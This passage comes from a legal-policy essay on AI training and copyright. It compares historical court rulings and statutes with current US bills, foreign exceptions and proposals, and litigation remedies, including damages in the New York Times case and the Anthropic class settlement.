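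Congress enacted neither the exemption nor the royalty. Sony had needed a new law after the 1981 ruling, but the 1984 ruling left the studios needing one, and they could not get it. They sold and rented films on cassette instead, and by the late 1980s they were earning more from home video than from American cinemas. Of all these disputes, this one gives the best reason to leave a court's ruling alone, because a royalty would have compensated the studios for a disaster that did not happen.

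Congress tried a royalty for music. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 put a small charge on digital audio recorders and blank media, but its definitions left out ordinary computers. Within a few years people were copying music on computers, and most of the copying was not subject to the charge.

### Websites and their users

In the 1990s courts had to decide whether a company was liable for what its users posted online. A Florida judge ruled in 1993 that the operator of a small bulletin board had infringed *Playboy*'s copyrights because his subscribers had uploaded its photographs, even though he said he had not known about the uploads. In 1995 a California judge held that Netcom, an internet provider, did not directly infringe when its computers automatically copied a user's message, but could be liable if it knew about the infringement and did nothing.

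Neither ruling bound other courts, and the difference between them could ruin a company with millions of users. Phone and internet companies lobbied for protection, while film and music companies wanted stronger rights against digital piracy. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gave something to both sides. Under its safe harbour, a host does not owe damages for its users' uploads if it meets several conditions, mainly that it promptly removes material when a rights holder reports it.

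Hosting companies gained most, because they could grow without checking every upload. Rights holders could get a file removed without suing, but they had to find it themselves, and another user could upload it again. Congress expected people to write and read takedown notices, but large platforms now receive millions of them from automated systems. In 2020 the Copyright Office concluded that the balance Congress had intended was "askew", to the disadvantage of rights holders.

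### Google Books

Google began scanning the collections of large research libraries in 2004 without asking the copyright owners. Anyone could search the text for free and see short extracts, which Google called snippets. The Authors Guild sued in September 2005, and a group of publishers followed in October.

The two sides announced a settlement in October 2008. Google would pay $125 million. In return, it could sell access to the full text of out-of-print books unless the owner objected, and it would pass 63% of the revenue to rights holders through a new registry. The parties had in effect written a compulsory licence with an opt-out. It would have covered orphan works, books that can't be licensed by ordinary contract because nobody can find their owners. The Justice Department, foreign governments, Google's competitors and many authors objected, and about 6,800 members of the class opted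 out.

Judge Denny Chin rejected the revised settlement in March 2011. He reasoned that the lawsuit was about scanning and snippets, but the settlement would let Google sell whole books in future. It would also give Google control over orphan works, which competitors could get only by copying the books first and being sued. Chin thought that who should look after these books, and on what terms, was "more appropriately decided by Congress" than by private parties with their own interests. The Senate had passed an orphan works bill in 2008, but the House never did, and no such bill has become law since.

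The publishers settled privately with Google in 2012, and the authors continued the case. Chin ruled in 2013 that the project was fair use. The Second Circuit agreed in October 2015, in an opinion by Judge Pierre Leval, whose 1990 article had introduced the idea of transformative use. By then Google had scanned more than 20 million books. Leval thought searching a book served a different purpose from reading it, but he acknowledged that the case "tests the boundaries of fair use".

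The limits Google had set on its product mattered a great deal to the result. A snippet was usually an eighth of a page. Repeating a search brought up the same snippets, and Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten. The plaintiffs' researchers spent weeks running searches and could recover at most 16% of a book, in scattered pieces. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016, more than ten years after the suit began.

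Google won, and everyone who uses the search benefited. The authors who had sued received nothing. Readers also got less than the proposed settlement had offered, because they can find a sentence in an out-of-print book but usually cannot read the book online. Judge Chin could approve or forbid the search engine, but he could not give readers access to the books and pay the owners unless the parties agreed on terms he could approve.

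### Who needed Congress

| Technology | Court's answer | What Congress did | Time from first major ruling to statute | Who gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Piano rolls | Not copies (1908) | Right for composers, with a two-cent licence (1909) | 1 year | Composers; Aeolian's rivals |
| Cable television | Not a performance (1968, 1974) | Liability, with a compulsory licence (1976) | 8 years | Programme owners got paid; cable kept its programmes |
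| Photocopying | Fair use (1973) | Limited exception for libraries (1976) | 3 years | Libraries; publishers outside the exception |
| Video recorder | Fair use; maker not liable (1984) | Nothing | None passed | Sony and viewers, later the studios |
| Online hosting | Conflicting (1993, 1995) | Safe harbour (1998) | 5 years | Hosting companies |
| Google Books | Settlement rejected (2011); fair use (2015) | Nothing | None passed | Google and people searching books |

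Whoever lost in court had to persuade Congress to act, while the winner only had to prevent a bill from passing. Most bills fail, so the winner had a large advantage. Winners gave up some of that advantage when they had another reason to bargain. Roll makers feared Aeolian, and cable companies wanted relief from regulation. Sony and Google had no comparable reason, and neither has had to pay a statutory fee.

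If Judge Stein holds that training is fair use and the higher courts agree, publishers will be in the same position as the studios after they lost in 1984. If he rules against the developers, those facing huge damages will probably go to Congress as quickly as Sony's supporters did in 1981. A court's ruling therefore helps to shape legislation even when the court hopes Congress will settle the question.

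Courts have not always sided with new technology, and the table omits some well-known losers. Napster, the music-sharing service, lost in 2001 and shut down. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet from thousands of tiny antennas, lost in the Supreme Court in 2014 and went bankrupt within months. The Court reasoned that Congress had written the 1976 Act largely to overturn *Fortnightly* and *Teleprompter*, and that Aereo was much like a cable company. But when Aereo asked for the cable companies' compulsory licence after the ruling, the Copyright Office told it that the licence did not cover internet services.

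### How far the comparison holds for AI

Piano rolls, cable systems and photocopiers delivered whole songs, films and articles. Language models mostly produce new text and, judging by the logs from the New York cases, rarely repeat a protected passage in ordinary use. This makes the case for payment weaker than it was for piano rolls, if payment is meant to replace lost sales of the same work. It also makes payment harder to arrange. Congress could set a royalty of two cents a roll because people could count the rolls, but a model may draw on millions of works to write one sentence, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

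*Google Books* is the closest precedent, since Google also copied entire works and showed the public very little of them. Developers rely on it heavily. The Copyright Alliance told Judge Stein in a brief supporting the plaintiffs that earlier fair use cases do not dictate the outcome of the case before him, and that *Google Books* is distinguishable. The cases do differ in at least two ways. A search result sends the reader to the book, whereas a chatbot's answer may leave the reader with no reason to look for it. Google's limits on what it displayed also held up against weeks of deliberate searching, while researchers got most of a Harry Potter novel out of two commercial chatbots. A developer with better filters would have a stronger case for relying on the precedent.

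The piano-roll case also resembles the dispute over whether a model's weights contain copies. Under the 1908 definition, the weights would not be a copy of a novel, because nobody can read the novel in them, just as nobody could read a song in a piano roll. Congress replaced that definition in 1976, and a copy is now any material object in which a work is fixed, by any method, if people can perceive the work "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". The Munich court took a similar position under European law when it found song lyrics in OpenAI's models.

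Another difference is that AI makes new works cheap to produce. Copyright responded to the printing press because books were expensive to write and cheap to copy, and every technology in the table made copying or distribution cheaper still. The law professor Mark Lemley, whom Dorrell quotes in *The AI copyright question has no easy answers*, suggests that copyright may matter less if society gets enough new work without it. James Grimmelmann, also a law professor, worries in the same article that a flood of poor material will distract people from better work. None of the earlier disputes tested either idea, because those technologies copied or distributed existing works. The studios, for example, feared that video recorders would let people watch their films without paying.

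In 1909, Congress chose a compulsory licence partly because one company had bought up the rights in advance. A few rich developers could do the same with exclusive licences for news archives or music catalogues. The new right covered only music published after the Act took effect, so manufacturers could keep using older songs for free. If Congress limited a training statute in the same way, developers would pay for new works but could keep training for free on everything already published, which is most of what they use.

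## Have legislatures done better?

Between 2018 and 2021, when few people outside computer science had heard of language models, lawmakers in Japan, the European Union and Singapore passed copyright exceptions that cover at least some AI training. Legislatures have made much less progress since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Members of Congress have introduced several bills, but none has become law. Britain has backed away from two plans, and Australia has ruled out one exception and is still debating what to do instead.

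### What a statute can do that a ruling cannot

A legislature can treat groups differently, for example by letting universities train on copyrighted works for free while charging companies with more than $100 million in revenue. A judge applying the four fair use factors can weigh whether a use is commercial, but has no authority to set a revenue threshold.

Congress can create institutions as well as rules. In Senate testimony in May 2026, Perlmutter (2026), the head of the Copyright Office, listed some that her office runs or oversees because Congress changed the law. They include a small claims tribunal, a directory of the people at internet companies who receive takedown notices, and a blanket compulsory licence for musical works.

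The music licence is the most useful model for AI. Before the Music Modernization Act of 2018, a streaming service that relied on the compulsory licence had to license tens of millions of songs one at a time, often without knowing who owned them. The Act replaced this with one licence for all songs. A service now reports each month which songs it has streamed and sends the royalties to a non-profit collective. The collective works out who owns each song, pays the owners, and keeps a public database of them. The streaming companies pay the collective's running costs.

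Statutes also usually apply only to what people do after they take effect. Anthropic started downloading pirated books in 2021, and four years later Judge Alsup ruled that keeping them was unlawful. A statute lets a company read the rule before deciding whether to buy books, although this helps only if the rule is clear.

The remaining argument is about authority. Whether novelists should earn less so that everyone can have cheaper AI is partly a question about who deserves what, and people who understand the law can still disagree about it. Elected lawmakers can settle it by a vote, and citizens who dislike the result can vote them out. In practice, though, hardly anyone chooses a representative based on copyright policy, which makes it easier for well-organised groups to influence the law.

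### Who writes copyright statutes?

Public choice theory assumes that voters, politicians and companies pursue their own interests in politics, as people do in markets. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a copyright rule costs 100 million people $2 a year each and earns five companies $30 million a year each. The public loses $200 million a year and the companies gain $150 million, so the rule does more harm than good. But each company has good reason to spend millions defending the rule, while a person who loses $2 a year has little reason to fight it.

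The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998 is the usual example. It added 20 years to existing and new copyrights, after lobbying by film studios, music publishers and the heirs of songwriters. When opponents challenged the Act in the Supreme Court, 17 economists, including Coase, pointed out that a longer copyright cannot encourage anyone to create a work that already exists. The Court deferred to Congress's judgment and upheld the Act in 2003.

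In *Copyright, Compromise, and Legislative History* (1987), the law professor Jessica Litman examined the records of the 1976 Copyright Act and its predecessors. She found that Congress had often made no independent judgment for courts to defer to. Members found copyright technical and contentious, so they asked the affected industries to negotiate with each other and then enacted most of what the industries agreed on.

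The method dates from 1905, when the Librarian of Congress invited authors, publishers, composers and others to a series of conferences to draft a new law. The makers of piano rolls and phonograph records were not invited, and the draft gave composers a right against them. They took their objections to Congress and eventually got the two-cent licence. Film companies also missed the conferences. The 1909 Act did not mention films, so Congress had to amend it three years later.

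The 1976 Act took about two decades of similar negotiations. In Litman's account, copyright owners got broad rights, and each industry that took part got a narrow exemption for its existing business. Industries that did not yet exist had no negotiators and got nothing, and the same was usually true of the public. Litman concluded that statutes made this way go out of date quickly because they record a deal among the industries that existed at the time.

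This account also affects how much respect a copyright statute deserves. The usual argument for deferring to Congress is that it can consider everyone's interests, not just those of the parties to a dispute. If its members mostly approved an agreement that the parties had written, they did not consider everyone's interests. A lawsuit is at least decided by someone who has no stake in it.

### Two rich sides

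The theory predicts that copyright owners will win easily as long as nobody with money opposes them, but such easy wins have become less likely. In January 2012, film and music companies seemed close to getting two bills against foreign piracy sites through Congress. Wikipedia closed its English-language site for a day, Google put a black bar over its logo, millions of people complained, and Congress dropped both bills within the week. AI companies are now among the richest in the world, while publishers, studios and record labels have lobbied for a century. Each side can pay experts to find weaknesses in the other's proposals, so lawmakers should get better information than they did in 1905.

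But two organised sides do not represent everyone. OpenAI and a large newspaper could agree on a licence that they can afford to administer but a start-up or volunteer project cannot. Writers without a publisher, people who release free models, and readers would still have no one negotiating for them. The 1998 online hosting law was a deal between two strong lobbies, and it did little for small creators.

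The other likely result is that each side blocks whatever the other proposes. That has been closer to events since 2022.

### Congress

In its recommendations of 20 March 2026, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the White House took the view that AI training is lawful but acknowledged that others disagree. According to Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, the White House asked Congress not to take "any actions that would impact the judiciary's resolution" of the question.

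The framework proposed licensing systems that would let rights holders negotiate payment from AI companies together "without incurring antitrust liability". Competitors who agree on a price normally risk a price-fixing case. A thousand small magazines might need to bargain as a group to get a developer's attention, and an antitrust exemption would make this safer. But it would not give the developer a reason to pay them if a court had already held that developers could train on their work without paying.

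Many members of Congress want to go further than this. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, released two days before the framework, generally follows the administration's priorities but differs notably from the framework on copyright. Her draft would declare that unauthorised training is not fair use. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, described a bipartisan coalition moving in the opposite direction from the White House after a Senate hearing in May.

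The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, updated on 17 November 2026, lists the main proposals. Some would determine who holds the entitlement, while others would only require developers to disclose what they copied.

| Proposal | What it would do | Who could control training | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRAIN Act | Let copyright owners demand training records | Left to the courts | Introduced in both houses |
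| CLEAR Act | Make developers tell the Copyright Office which copyrighted works they used | Left to the courts | Introduced in the Senate |
| COPIED Media Act | Create liability for training on works that carry a digital record of their origin | The rights holder, for those works | Introduced in the Senate |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Create liability for using copyrighted works or personal data without express consent | The rights holder | Introduced in the Senate |
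| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Declare that unauthorised training is not fair use | The rights holder | Discussion draft |

The TRAIN Act has supporters from both parties in both houses. Under the Senate bill, a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained on her work could ask the clerk of a federal court for a subpoena. The developer would have to hand over copies of the training material or records that identify the works in it. If the developer refused, a court would presume it had copied her work unless it proved otherwise.

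A novelist cannot easily find out whether her book is in a dataset without suing, and she can't responsibly sue without some reason to think it is. The bill would let her check first. But it would not settle whether the copying was lawful, so if the courts hold that training is fair use, she could prove her book was used and still not be owed payment. Because the bill leaves that question open, it may be easier to reconcile with the White House's position than the others are.

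The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in July 2025, is much more ambitious. It would create a new claim, separate from copyright infringement, against a company that uses covered data without "express, prior consent", so a developer might be unable to rely on fair use. This would give rights holders a strong property rule, and a developer that could not identify the owner of a work would have to leave it out.

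None of the five proposals, as the Congressional Research Service describes them, would set up a compulsory licence or a body to collect fees. Congress's power to build such institutions is one of the best arguments for letting it decide, but its members have so far shown little interest in using that power here. The Copyright Office doubted the case for compulsory licences and opt-outs, and recommended letting the licensing market develop "without government intervention" for now.

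The Congressional Research Service describes what Congress could do next but doesn't recommend any of it. Congress could define when training is fair use, impose liability, require disclosure or wait for more court rulings. If it wants developers to get licences, it must also consider whether they can find and pay so many copyright owners. The options include collecting societies, licences from companies that already hold large catalogues, compulsory licences, and technical tools for opting out.

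Congress has at least gathered evidence. At a Senate hearing in July 2025, Giella reports, the novelist David Baldacci, a plaintiff in New York, said that when he discovered an AI system could generate storylines like his, it felt as if someone had "stolen" everything he had created. Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer for the authors who sued Meta, accused Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of the largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in the country's history. A hearing can also include people who have no lawsuit, but the organisers have to invite them, and nobody cross-examines the witnesses as a lawyer would at trial.

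The Copyright Alliance's *Copyright in Congress* describes AI as one of Congress's two main copyright issues in 2025, along with court orders to block foreign piracy sites. None of the AI training bills appears to have passed either house. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

States cannot fill much of this gap, because federal law displaces state rights that are equivalent to copyright. They may be freer to require disclosure. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers to post a summary of their training data and state whether it includes copyrighted works.

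### Three early exceptions

Japan changed its law with little of this conflict. It had allowed copying for computer analysis since 2010, and in 2018 its parliament replaced that provision with a broader one, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act. It lets anyone, including companies, use a work for data analysis or another purpose that does not involve enjoying the ideas or feelings the work expresses. Training a model normally qualifies because extracting word patterns from a novel does not involve enjoying it. Copyright owners have no right to opt out or to be paid.

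The provision does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", a phrase that lawmakers did not define. In 2024 an advisory committee of Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gave the example of copying a database that its owner sells for use in data analysis. The committee also thought that the exception might not cover training a model in order to reproduce the creative expression in particular works. Its guidance does not bind judges. In August 2025 the newspapers Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi sued the AI search company Perplexity in Tokyo for copying their articles, so Japan's courts may now have to consider how far the exception goes.

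The exception Singapore passed in 2021 covers copying for "computational data analysis", which the statute defines to include using a work as an example to improve a computer program. Commercial developers can rely on it, and publishers cannot remove the right through their terms of service. Developers must have lawful access to the work, so they may not break through a paywall. The statute also limits when they can knowingly use pirated copies. Developers in Singapore therefore know more about their legal position than American ones do. They know that they do not need a licence to analyse a book they have lawfully obtained, and that downloading a pirate library would be risky.

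The European Union's exception is less generous to developers. The European Commission's 2016 proposal for the 2019 directive included only the exception for research organisations, and lawmakers added the one for commercial users during the negotiations. That exception, Article 4, requires lawful access to the work and lets the owner reserve the right "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for works online. The developer holds the entitlement by default, but the owner can take it back at no charge by giving notice.

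That notice has caused most of the trouble. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures while building a dataset in 2021. His picture agency's website prohibited automated downloading, but said so in ordinary English. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024 under the research exception, and suggested in passing that ordinary English might be machine-readable if software could understand it. The appeal court also ruled for LAION in December 2025, but did not think the notice had been machine-readable with the technology of 2021. An Amsterdam court found that publishers had not reserved their rights against a news-monitoring company because their websites' instructions excluded only named AI crawlers.

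Rights holders abroad have used this experience as a warning. In a letter to Australia's prime minister on 19 October 2026, News/Media Alliance (2026) and other organisations wrote that opt-outs "don't work in practice". These organisations have an interest in the outcome, but the two cases support part of their complaint, because the owners in both had tried to refuse and failed. A notice on one website also does not protect copies of the same photograph elsewhere.

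The EU has kept the exception and added rules around it. Under the 2024 AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for respecting opt-outs and must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The 2019 directive requires the Commission to review that directive no earlier than June 2026. In March 2026 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for fuller disclosure and a way to pay creators. The Commission has apparently not yet proposed a change to Article 4.

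These three legislatures gave developers and owners a rule in advance. They could act quickly partly because the stakes looked small. Companies that analysed text in 2018 were mostly building search tools, translation systems and statistics, and few novelists feared that such products would compete with them. The lack of opposition made the laws easier to pass, but many of the people who now object did not know then that they had reason to. This is Litman's problem in reverse, because future developers gained from the deal while future opponents were missing from the negotiations.

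### Britain and Australia

Britain has allowed text and data mining for non-commercial research since 2014. In 2022 its government announced plans to extend this to any purpose, with no opt-out for copyright holders. Creative industries protested, and a minister said the following February that the plan would not go ahead. In December 2024 a new government consulted on an exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's, and called this its preferred option. The consultation received more than 11,500 responses. Of those who answered the online questionnaire, 88% wanted to require developers to get a licence in every case, and 3% supported the government's preferred option. These people chose to respond, and many had help from campaigns, so the figures reflect organisation more than public opinion.

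The House of Lords, Parliament's unelected chamber, then tried repeatedly to add transparency duties for AI companies to a data bill. The elected House of Commons removed them each time. The eventual compromise required the government to publish a report and an economic assessment within nine months. The government published the report on 18 March 2026 and announced that it no longer preferred the opt-out, but it did not choose an alternative.

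By October it was unclear which department was now responsible for AI and copyright. Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, asked a minister about this in a letter of 13 October, published as the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026). She wrote that the government "has yet to set out what regulatory action it intends to take". She also asked about a consultation on digital replicas due that summer and a promised review of the tools creators can use to control their works online.

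ALCS's *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026), an interview with Dinenage by a society that collects royalties for writers, names Elton John and Paul McCartney among the government's critics. Famous musicians and thousands of authors stopped an exception they disliked. Public choice theory would not lead us to expect this of scattered individuals, although they had publishers and record companies on their side. They have not obtained the licensing rule most of them wanted. British creators still have their old rights, but as Getty found, those rights are hard to enforce against a developer that trains its models abroad.

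Australia also seemed to begin with a decision. In October 2025 Attorney-General Rowland ruled out a text and data mining exception, saying in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges* that this was "providing certainty to Australian creators". The government turned to licensing instead. Milicevic and Giles (2025) explained in *Copyright and AI* that the government would consider a licence set by statute, a licence run by collecting societies, and voluntary deals.

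The certainty lasted about nine months. In July 2026, *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic and other AI companies were offering billions of dollars in data centres and wanted a copyright exemption for training on local work. *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reported that they also proposed a fund for creative workers. APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters, led a delegation to Parliament and an open letter with more than 7,000 signatures, according to *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations* (AdNews, 2026).

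The dispute divided the cabinet. Guardian Australia's *AI companies want to water down Australia's copyright laws* described the industry minister and the assistant minister for the digital economy as keenest on investment, and Rowland and the arts minister as determined to protect creators. On 15 July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, seemed to settle the dispute in a speech reported by Manfredi (2026) in *Australia vs. AI*. He said, "Not everything produced in Australia is up for grabs," and promised that artists would control whether companies used their work and at what price.

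Two months later the press obtained proposals that appeared to go the other way. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) described them as allowing training on local content. News/Media Alliance understood from press reports that ministers were considering a safe harbour for developers that either paid into a fund or signed a set number of deals with rights holders. Ministers were also considering an extended collective licence, under which a society can license the works of people who never joined it unless they opt out. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative industry groups, complained on 2 November that the government still had not released a draft.

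A statute that granted developers a safe harbour after a set number of deals could satisfy both lobbies and still neglect other people. A developer would sign with the largest record company and the largest newspaper group first, because those deals bring in the most material per negotiation. Once it reached the required number, it could use everyone else's work under the safe harbour. Even News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, objected that this would help only "the lucky few with whom AI developers deign to negotiate".

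In its final report, tabled on 24 November, a parliamentary committee recommended that the government make it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid by companies that train language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that do not comply (Recommendation 31). In *AI is learning from creators' work*, Bansal (2026) points out that the committee did not say how the payments would work, and that it wants both stronger copyright and more AI investment. The committee also left unclear whether an owner who is offered the payment could still refuse.

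Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reports that both the governing Labor party and the opposition Coalition support the recommendation, but that the music industry still opposes changing the law. APRA AMCOS's *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026) welcomes the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work. These positions are consistent, because a songwriter who can already refuse consent has little to gain from a scheme that might replace that right with a payment. The government expects to publish draft legislation in early 2027. The law firm Shine Lawyers is investigating a class action against OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, so an Australian court may also have to decide whether training without consent was lawful.

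### India's single payment

India has the most detailed proposal for making developers pay. *One Nation One License One Payment*, which a government committee published in December 2025, would let developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and owners could not refuse. In return, a company that earned money from its model would pay a percentage of its revenue to a new central body, which would pass the money to collecting societies to pay the creators. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and the parties could challenge it in court.

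Charging developers a share of revenue avoids having to work out what each book contributed to a model, and a start-up with no sales would owe nothing. But somebody would still have to divide the money between, say, a Hindi novelist and a newspaper in Chennai. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade group, dissented and asked for an exception that would let developers use works for free unless the owner opted out. Many owners disliked losing the right to refuse use of their work. The government asked for comments and has apparently not yet put a bill before Parliament. The news agency ANI has been suing OpenAI in the Delhi High Court since November 2024, so in India too a court could rule before the legislature acts.

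### Back to the judges

| Place | Rule or proposal on training | Stage | What judges may have to decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | Free, with no opt-out | In force since 2019 | When training unreasonably harms an owner |
| Singapore | Free for works lawfully accessed | In force since 2021 | What lawful access means |
| European Union | Free unless the owner opts out | In force; review due from June 2026 | Which opt-outs count; how far the exception covers generative AI |
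| United Kingdom | No replacement for the opt-out plan | Plan no longer preferred since March 2026 | How existing law treats training |
| Australia | Payment, by an undecided method | Draft law expected in early 2027 | Whether past training was lawful |
| India | Compulsory licence for a share of revenue | Proposal of December 2025 | Whether training infringes now; challenges to the royalty rate |

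All three of the laws in force leave an important phrase for judges to interpret. So does the American safe harbour of 1998, which protects a website only if it does not ignore facts that make infringement "apparent". Viacom and YouTube litigated over what that meant from 2007 until they settled in 2014. Two American bills, the TRAIN and CLEAR Acts, would leave judges with even more to do because they would not change fair use.

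Legislators often choose vague wording deliberately. It lets two sides vote for the same text while expecting different results, and it gives the law some room to adapt. The two-cent royalty on piano rolls needed no interpretation, but it stayed in force for nearly seventy years.

Even an unclear statute can make a judge's job easier. The European legislature had already decided that commercial mining was allowed and that owners could stop it, so the Hamburg appeal court did not have to make that choice. It had to decide whether a computer could have read a notice on a website in 2021, and it could do so from evidence about the software of the time. Judge Chhabria, by contrast, had to ask whether language models would eventually ruin the market for new novels.

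## Should developers need permission, or only have to pay?

Developers might not have to stop training even if a court rules that it infringes copyright, because the judge would still have to choose a remedy. An order to stop copying gives the owner a property rule, meaning the developer needs permission, while an award of money alone creates a liability rule, under which the developer can keep copying as long as it pays. A legislature can write either rule into a statute in advance, but a court has to choose at the end of a lawsuit, from a short list of remedies that Congress designed for more ordinary infringement.

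### What a court can order

The Copyright Act gives judges four main remedies. A judge can issue an injunction ordering the infringer to stop, and can order the destruction of infringing copies and the articles used to make them. The owner can recover actual damages, meaning its own losses plus any of the infringer's profits from the infringement not already counted in those losses. Owners who registered in time can instead choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss.

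Actual damages are the remedy closest to a licence fee, because courts often measure the loss by what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller for the same use. For one article among millions, that might be a few dollars, so hardly any owner would sue for it.

Destruction of a model is probably the remedy developers have most reason to fear. In its original complaint of December 2023, the Times asked the court to order the destruction of every GPT model and training set that incorporated its articles. The statute probably allows this if a model's weights contain copies. But the weights also hold what the model learned from millions of works that belong to other people or to nobody. A judge is not required to order destruction and might instead require a better filter or give the developer time to retrain.

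Injunctions became harder to get after *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). MercExchange owned a patent on a way of selling goods online, and a jury found that eBay had infringed it. The appeals court thought an injunction should almost always follow. The Supreme Court disagreed and required the owner to show four things:

1. it has suffered an injury that a court cannot repair later;
2. money would not be adequate compensation;
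3. the balance of hardship between the two sides favours an injunction;
4. an injunction would not harm the public interest.

The Second Circuit has applied this test to copyright since 2010. Justice Kennedy added in *eBay* that money may be enough when the patented invention is a small component of a product and the owner is using the threat of an injunction for leverage. A single newspaper's archive also looks like a small component of a model trained on much of the web.

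The Times argued the other side of this question in *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), where the Supreme Court held that it and other publishers had infringed freelance writers' copyrights by putting their articles in electronic databases. The Court said that an injunction did not have to follow, and suggested that the parties, the courts or Congress could find a way to keep the articles available and pay the writers.

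Publishers suing AI companies can cite the licences they have sold to other developers as evidence against fair use, because those licences help to show that a market for training data exists. But the same licences can weaken their case for an injunction, because they suggest that the publishers will accept money instead. The *eBay* Court refused to treat willingness to license as an automatic bar to an injunction, so the publishers could still argue that money is inadequate because nobody can measure how many readers they are losing. That argument is hard to reconcile with their claim that training data has a market price.

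If Stein found infringement but refused an injunction, OpenAI could train its next model on the same articles and the publishers would have to sue again. He might instead set a royalty for future use, as judges sometimes do in patent cases. That would amount to a compulsory licence between the parties, and owners who had not sued would get nothing.

### From 10.8 million articles to $1.6 trillion

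The Times's *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) demands "billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages". The amount depends mainly on what counts as one work.

| What counts as one work | Number | At $750 each (minimum) | At $30,000 each (ordinary maximum) | At $150,000 each (maximum if wilful) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each article asserted by all the publishers | 10.8 million | $8.1 billion | $324 billion | $1.62 trillion |
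| Each article allegedly used in training | 6.3 million | $4.7 billion | $189 billion | $945 billion |
| Each article asserted by the Times | 6.03 million | $4.5 billion | $181 billion | $905 billion |
| Each daily issue of the Times, 1928 to 2024 | About 35,400 | $27 million | $1.1 billion | $5.3 billion |

The second row comes from OpenAI's brief, as reported by PPC Land. According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts say that only 6.3 million of the articles went into training. The last row is a rough estimate, assuming one issue a day.

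Registration rules could reduce these figures further. An owner cannot claim statutory damages if the infringement began before registration, unless the owner registered within three months of publication. OpenAI disputes the ownership and registration of millions of the articles, according to PayAuthors.

The rule on compilations could matter even more. An owner gets one award per work in a lawsuit, however many times the defendant copied it, and the Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. A newspaper issue is a compilation of articles. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), the Second Circuit allowed one award per music album, not per song, because the owners had issued the songs as albums. On that reasoning, the Times might get one award per printed issue. It could reply that it publishes articles individually on its website, but that argument is weaker for a newspaper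 printed in 1941. The publishers have asked Stein to rule that damages run per article, which would raise the minimum for the Times alone by a factor of about 170.

The highest figures are also unrealistic because they require wilful infringement, which is hard to prove against a company that had good reason to think its use was fair. A court might find an enormous total unconstitutional.

Even so, the range greatly affects bargaining. Suppose OpenAI thinks it has a 90% chance of winning against the Times on fair use. If the minimum award is $4.5 billion, a 10% chance of losing means an expected loss of at least $450 million, and OpenAI has good reason to settle. If the minimum is $27 million, the expected loss at that minimum is less than $3 million, which is less than a trial would cost. A technical rule about compilations could therefore change the price of a settlement more than any likely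 change in the odds on fair use.

By comparison, press reports in 2025 put Amazon's licence for Times content at $20 million to $25 million a year. At $750 per article, the minimum award would equal about 180 years of fees at $25 million a year.

The publishers also have a lot to lose. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), a ruling for OpenAI would be a massive blow to their ability to charge AI companies for content. When both sides fear losing this much, they may prefer to settle, as the parties did in *Bartz*.

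### The *Bartz* settlement

After ruling that Anthropic's pirated library was not fair use, Judge Alsup let the authors sue as a class. The class eventually covered 482,460 books, so statutory damages could have ranged from $362 million to $72 billion. Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review the decision to allow a class, but in August 2025, before that court responded, it agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. Alsup gave preliminary approval in October. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín took over the case and gave final approval on 20 July 2026, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

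The settlement works out at about $3,000 per book, four times the ordinary statutory minimum. To qualify, a book needed a standard commercial identifier and a copyright registration within five years of publication. The registration also had to predate Anthropic's download of the book or fall within three months of publication. These conditions excluded most of the seven million pirated copies, although some of those were duplicates. Some authors were excluded only because their publishers had not registered their books. Macmillan accepted that this was largely its own mistake and promised to pay its excluded authors what they would have received, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

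Owners claimed 449,731 of the books, or 93%, a very high rate for a class action. The lawyers first asked for $300 million, then for $187.5 million, and the judge awarded them about $101.6 million. After fees and costs, the owners of each claimed book should receive a little over $3,100. For trade books still under contract, the author and publisher split this equally by default. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculates that the publisher Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, would receive about $21 million. Many authors resented sharing the money.

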